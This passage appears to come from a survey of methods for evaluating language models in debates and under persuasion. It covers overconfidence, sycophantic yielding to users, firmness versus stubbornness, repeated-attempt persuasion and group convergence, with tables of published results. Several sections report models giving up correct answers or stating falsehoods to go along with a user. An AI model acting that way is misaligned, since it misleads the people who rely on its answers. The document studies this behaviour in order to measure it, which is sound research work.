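| Copies, told that the opponent is equally capable | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 50 points |
| The same, with each side's number shown to the other | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 48 points |
| Copies, told that their chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 14 points |

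Well-calibrated debaters win as often as they predict, so over many debates their stated chances of winning must average 50%. An average of 83% is clearly too high, and so is any average above 50% in a debate between copies. Prasad and Nguyen describe it as mathematically impossible for both sides to be confident of winning, but that is too strong for a single debate. Both debaters may have some reason for optimism, because each has just written a speech that the other hasn't seen.

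Both sides claimed at least a 75% chance of winning in 37 of the 60 debates between different models. Well-calibrated debaters could do this in at most a third of their debates. For example, in three debates, both might claim 75% in the first, and only the winner might claim it in the other two, with each debater winning one. Each would then win, on average, 1.5 of the two debates in which it claimed 75%, or 75% of them.

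The steady rise in confidence is a second error. New arguments should sometimes raise a debater's confidence and sometimes lower it, and a debater who starts out too confident should on average become less so. Asking the models to consider why the opponent might win cut the rise to 3 points, but they still finished at 70%, so the two opponents' estimates added up to 140% instead of 100%. People are overconfident too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which American college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average.

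A model told to win a debate may give an estimate of its chances that suits its role. To test this, an evaluator could give the transcript to a fresh copy of the model that has no side and ask it for each debater's chances. If the copy's estimates were sensible, that would suggest the model can assess the debate but the role distorts its answer.

The ten models date from early 2025 or before and include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and QwQ-32B. There seems to be no published repeat with newer models. Newer models judge their own answers better on single questions. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was about 7 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 17 for the older Claude Sonnet 4, but the models faced no opponent. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts of its own success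 on mathematical conjectures were useful for ranking the problems but badly wrong as probabilities. So it would be unwise to assume either that the problem in debates has gone away or that it is as bad as it was.

Exchanging arguments doesn't necessarily make confidence better calibrated. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) reports that agents' confidence in the second round of a debate had a correlation of 0.69 with their first-round confidence, but only 0.10 with being right. Hearing only one side can also mislead people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, human judges who talked to a single AI advocate became more confident, going from 57% to 73%, but slightly less accurate.

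### Yielding compared with a control

Like tests of persuasion, tests of yielding need a control, because models often change their answers without any pressure. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer exam questions. Where the copies disagreed, each answered again under three conditions. Copies changed their answers 37% of the time when they only had to reconsider, 47% when they saw the other copies' answers, and 51% when they also saw the others' reasoning. Most of the changes would therefore probably have happened without the other copies' influence.

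Of the 3,277 answers the model kept after reconsidering, it changed 960 to another copy's answer once it could see that answer. Of these changes, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong and 316 from one wrong answer to another. A single rate of yielding would not distinguish these three outcomes. Exchanging reasoning also did not improve the group's majority vote, which was right 77.35% of the time both with the exchange and with reconsideration alone.

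The wording of the challenge matters as much as the control. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each model judged whether an action was wrong in 240 short moral cases, and a user then disagreed with its verdict. The control was identical except that it left out the user's disagreement. The table gives the rise in changed verdicts, in percentage points, for four of the models.

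| Model | User fairly confidently states the opposite view | User mildly questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

How much a model yielded to stated opinions was almost unrelated to how much it yielded to challenges that stated no opinion (the average rank correlation was −0.01). Claude Opus 5's answers did not shift under either of the two challenges in the table. The effects were also nearly 40 points larger on cases where a model's answers had varied when the researchers asked repeatedly. A test made up mostly of easy cases will therefore make a model look firmer than it would be on hard cases.

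Under pressure on arithmetic problems, one model redid the calculation and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any new working. Both count as changed answers, so an evaluator also has to read the working to tell them apart.

### A model that debates itself

*Bias in the Mirror* (Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis, 2025) used debates to test how firmly models hold opinions. A model first rated its agreement with a statement from −10 to 10. Two copies of the model then debated the statement, one for and one against, with two speeches each. The model read the debate and rated the statement again. The statements came from a political questionnaire, with some misinformation and nonsense added. In another version, the copy defending the model's original opinion was told to argue badly.

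| Model | Spread of repeated answers | Shift when the question was reworded | Shift after a fair debate | Shift after a lopsided debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.09 | 2.49 | 3.39 |
| Mistral Large | 1.30 | 0.50 | 1.85 | 4.79 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 0.18 | 0.28 | 3.45 | 3.60 |
| Llama 3.1, smallest version | 0.09 | 0.34 | 8.82 | 8.91 |
| Qwen2, 72B | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

The smallest Llama model gave almost the same rating every time the researchers asked, but its rating moved nearly nine points after a debate. Consistent answers are therefore poor evidence of a firm opinion. The model's rating also moved about as far when its own side argued badly as when both sides argued well, so the quality of the arguments seems to have made little difference. Mistral Large was much more sensitive to argument quality.

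Rennard and colleagues interpret a small shift as a sign of entrenched bias. Qwen2's small shift may reflect such a bias, or the model may have made little use of the debate text. Position bias could also explain some of the shifts, because in the published prompts the copy that agrees with the statement always has the last turn.

Twenty people rated 16 of the statements before and after debates. Their opinions generally moved less than the models' did, except on misinformation and nonsense, and nobody moved even one point on abortion rights. The models are from 2024 or earlier, so their individual scores are weak evidence about current ones.

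### Firmness and stubbornness

A resistance rating makes sense in *AREG*, where one side tries to keep its money and every concession is a loss. It is less suitable for arguments, because a model that always repeated its first answer would get a perfect rating even when that answer was wrong.

Many tests measure only how well a model resists pressure to change its answer. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by showing them an argument for a wrong answer after they had answered correctly. The models gave up between 17.5% of their correct answers (a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model) and 97.3% (Llama 3.1 8B), with GPT-5.1 at 23.4%. A low figure could mean that a model judges arguments well or that it never changes its answers.

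*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) tests models with both false and true challenges. If the model's first answer is right, a simulated user argues for a wrong one over three turns. If it is wrong, the user argues for the right one. After each turn, the researchers ask the model the original question again, without adding this check to the conversation. The difference between the share of corrections a model accepts and the share of right answers it gives up shows whether it can tell the two kinds of challenge apart.

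The researchers also trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B only to resist false challenges, and another to resist false challenges and accept true ones.

| Questions | Training | Right answers given up | Corrections accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | None | 96.7% | 98.7% | 2 |
| Knowledge | Resist only | 6.6% | 14.4% | 8 |
| Knowledge | Resist and accept | 73.5% | 89.4% | 16 |
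| Safety | None | 94.2% | 71.7% | −23 |
| Safety | Resist only | 0.7% | 1.2% | 1 |
| Safety | Resist and accept | 14.0% | 70.3% | 56 |

The model trained only to resist challenges scored very well on resistance because it rejected almost all of them, including valid ones. The model trained both to resist invalid challenges and to accept valid ones was much better at telling them apart on safety questions, but it still gave up most of its right answers on knowledge questions.

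On knowledge questions, GPT-4o gave up 51% of its correct answers and accepted 85% of corrections, a difference of 34 points. Tan and colleagues write that it kept its correct answer in only 27% of cases, but 27% is the share of all questions that it still answered correctly. It answered 56% correctly at the start, so it kept about half of its correct answers.

Accepting a correction isn't always a sign of good reasoning either. When the user only repeated the right answer and gave no argument, the open models accepted 84% of corrections, at least as many as when the user gave reasons. Comparing true challenges with false ones is also imperfect, because the true challenges all concern questions the model got wrong, about which it was probably less sure. An evaluator could instead take one question the model got wrong and run two conversations, with the user arguing for the right answer in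 one and a different wrong answer in the other, at the same length and in the same tone. A model that weighs reasons should switch to the user's answer more often in the first conversation.

### When a model gives way

A test of endurance also needs to record when a model yields. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) tested six older or smaller models over four persuasive turns, again with a separate question after each. For Llama 3.2 3B, 82.5% of changes came right after the first turn, while GPT-4o-mini held out much longer. But the reported average turn counts a model that never yielded as yielding at turn six, so it mixes how often a model yields with how soon. Reporting the share of answers unchanged after each turn would show both.

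Asking the models to state their confidence made them give in sooner, so evaluators should ask a separate copy of the model instead. They should do the same when asking for forecasts of an opponent's moves.

Results also depend on whether the model remembers earlier attempts. In *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion* (Cai, 2026), one model tried to make another, DeepSeek-Chat, give false answers to 50 factual questions. It had up to eight attempts per question, each in a new conversation. In the simplest version of the test, DeepSeek-Chat gave the false answer at least once for 48 of the 50 questions.

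Cai argues that a model that has refused once tends to keep refusing for consistency, so an ordinary conversation makes it look more resistant than it is. This is plausible, but DeepSeek-Chat started afresh on every attempt in all five versions of the test, so there is no ordinary conversation to compare with. Repeated attempts also raise the overall chance of success. If each of the eight attempts had an independent 33% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 96% (1 − 0.67⁸). The result therefore shows that the model is vulnerable to someone who can keep starting again, not that most single attempts work.

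A model may give a false answer to go along with the request, without believing it. An LLM judge classified about 85% of the successes in the simplest version as stating the false answer as fact, and the rest as following instructions. The judge was DeepSeek-Chat itself, so people should check a sample of these labels.

### Whether a debater can say what happened

A debater that has lost track of the argument may still sound convincing. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* examines 51 debates, 38 between a person and a model and 13 between models. Fifteen listeners heard the debates read aloud. The five who didn't know that AI was involved reported changing their minds 62% of the time, compared with about 34% for those who knew.

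Four models and five professional annotators then judged whether each argument in the transcripts was supported by reasons, whether those reasons were relevant, whether the speaker had dealt with counterarguments, and who had won. The annotators agreed closely with one another about the arguments (an average kappa of 0.86) but much less about the winner (0.41). The models' agreement with the annotators ranged from 0 to 0.6, depending on the model and the question. The models were also less consistent. They chose the side they had given more points as the winner 55% of the time, compared with 73% for people.

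The researchers conclude that models can persuade without understanding the debate, but their experiment can't quite show this because no model had to explain a debate it had taken part in. To avoid favouritism, the researchers used versions of GPT-4 and ChatGPT as debaters and GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek R1 as assessors. A disagreement about how strong an argument is may also reflect different standards more than a failure to follow the argument.

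A more direct test would ask the debater factual questions about the debate. After the closing speech, the evaluator could ask which objections it had left unanswered, whether its opponent had changed the definition of a key term, and what each side had conceded. People would prepare the answer key from the transcript. A second model that had only read the debate would answer the same questions, to show whether taking part helps or hinders a model in keeping track of the debate. If a debater wins but can't name an objection it ignored, evaluators have good reason to doubt that ignoring it was a tactic.

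### Groups that agree too soon

Models that play several people in a discussion tend to drift towards agreement. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to compare this with how people behave. They recruited 2,832 people in the United States, split them into 708 groups of four, and assigned each group one of 107 controversial topics. Participants privately rated their agreement with the topic on a six-step scale from −2.5 to 2.5, before and after three rounds of discussion. In each round, they wrote a short post and chatted for four minutes with a different member of the group.

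The researchers next replaced each person with a language model that received the person's background, first rating, reasons and first post. The models wrote the rest of the discussion.

Chuang and colleagues measure premature agreement by comparing the spread of opinions in a group at the start and end. Suppose four members begin at −2.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 2.5, which has a standard deviation of 1.80. If they finish at −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.50, a change of −1.30. The average change was close to zero in the human groups but clearly negative in the groups of models, both in what the models posted and in their private ratings.

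Errors also built up as the models relied on one another's messages. GPT-5 mini's stance differed from the person's by 1.04 points on average when it continued a real conversation, and by 1.28 when models had written the conversation. Training Llama 3.1 8B on the human messages brought its groups much closer to the human pattern, even though the training covered only single messages.

The comparison of the spread of opinions uses seven topics with a scientific answer, such as whether the position of the planets at birth influences personality. A model playing a believer in astrology may drift towards the scientific answer because it learned that answer in training, rather than because the others persuaded it. As a control, each model gives its second rating without any discussion. If the opinions still converge, the models are failing to stay in character, which is a different fault from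 being swayed by the group.

The spread can also stay stable while members' positions change a lot. If all four members move one point in the same direction, or two of them exchange positions, the standard deviation stays the same. Evaluators should therefore also report how far each member moved.
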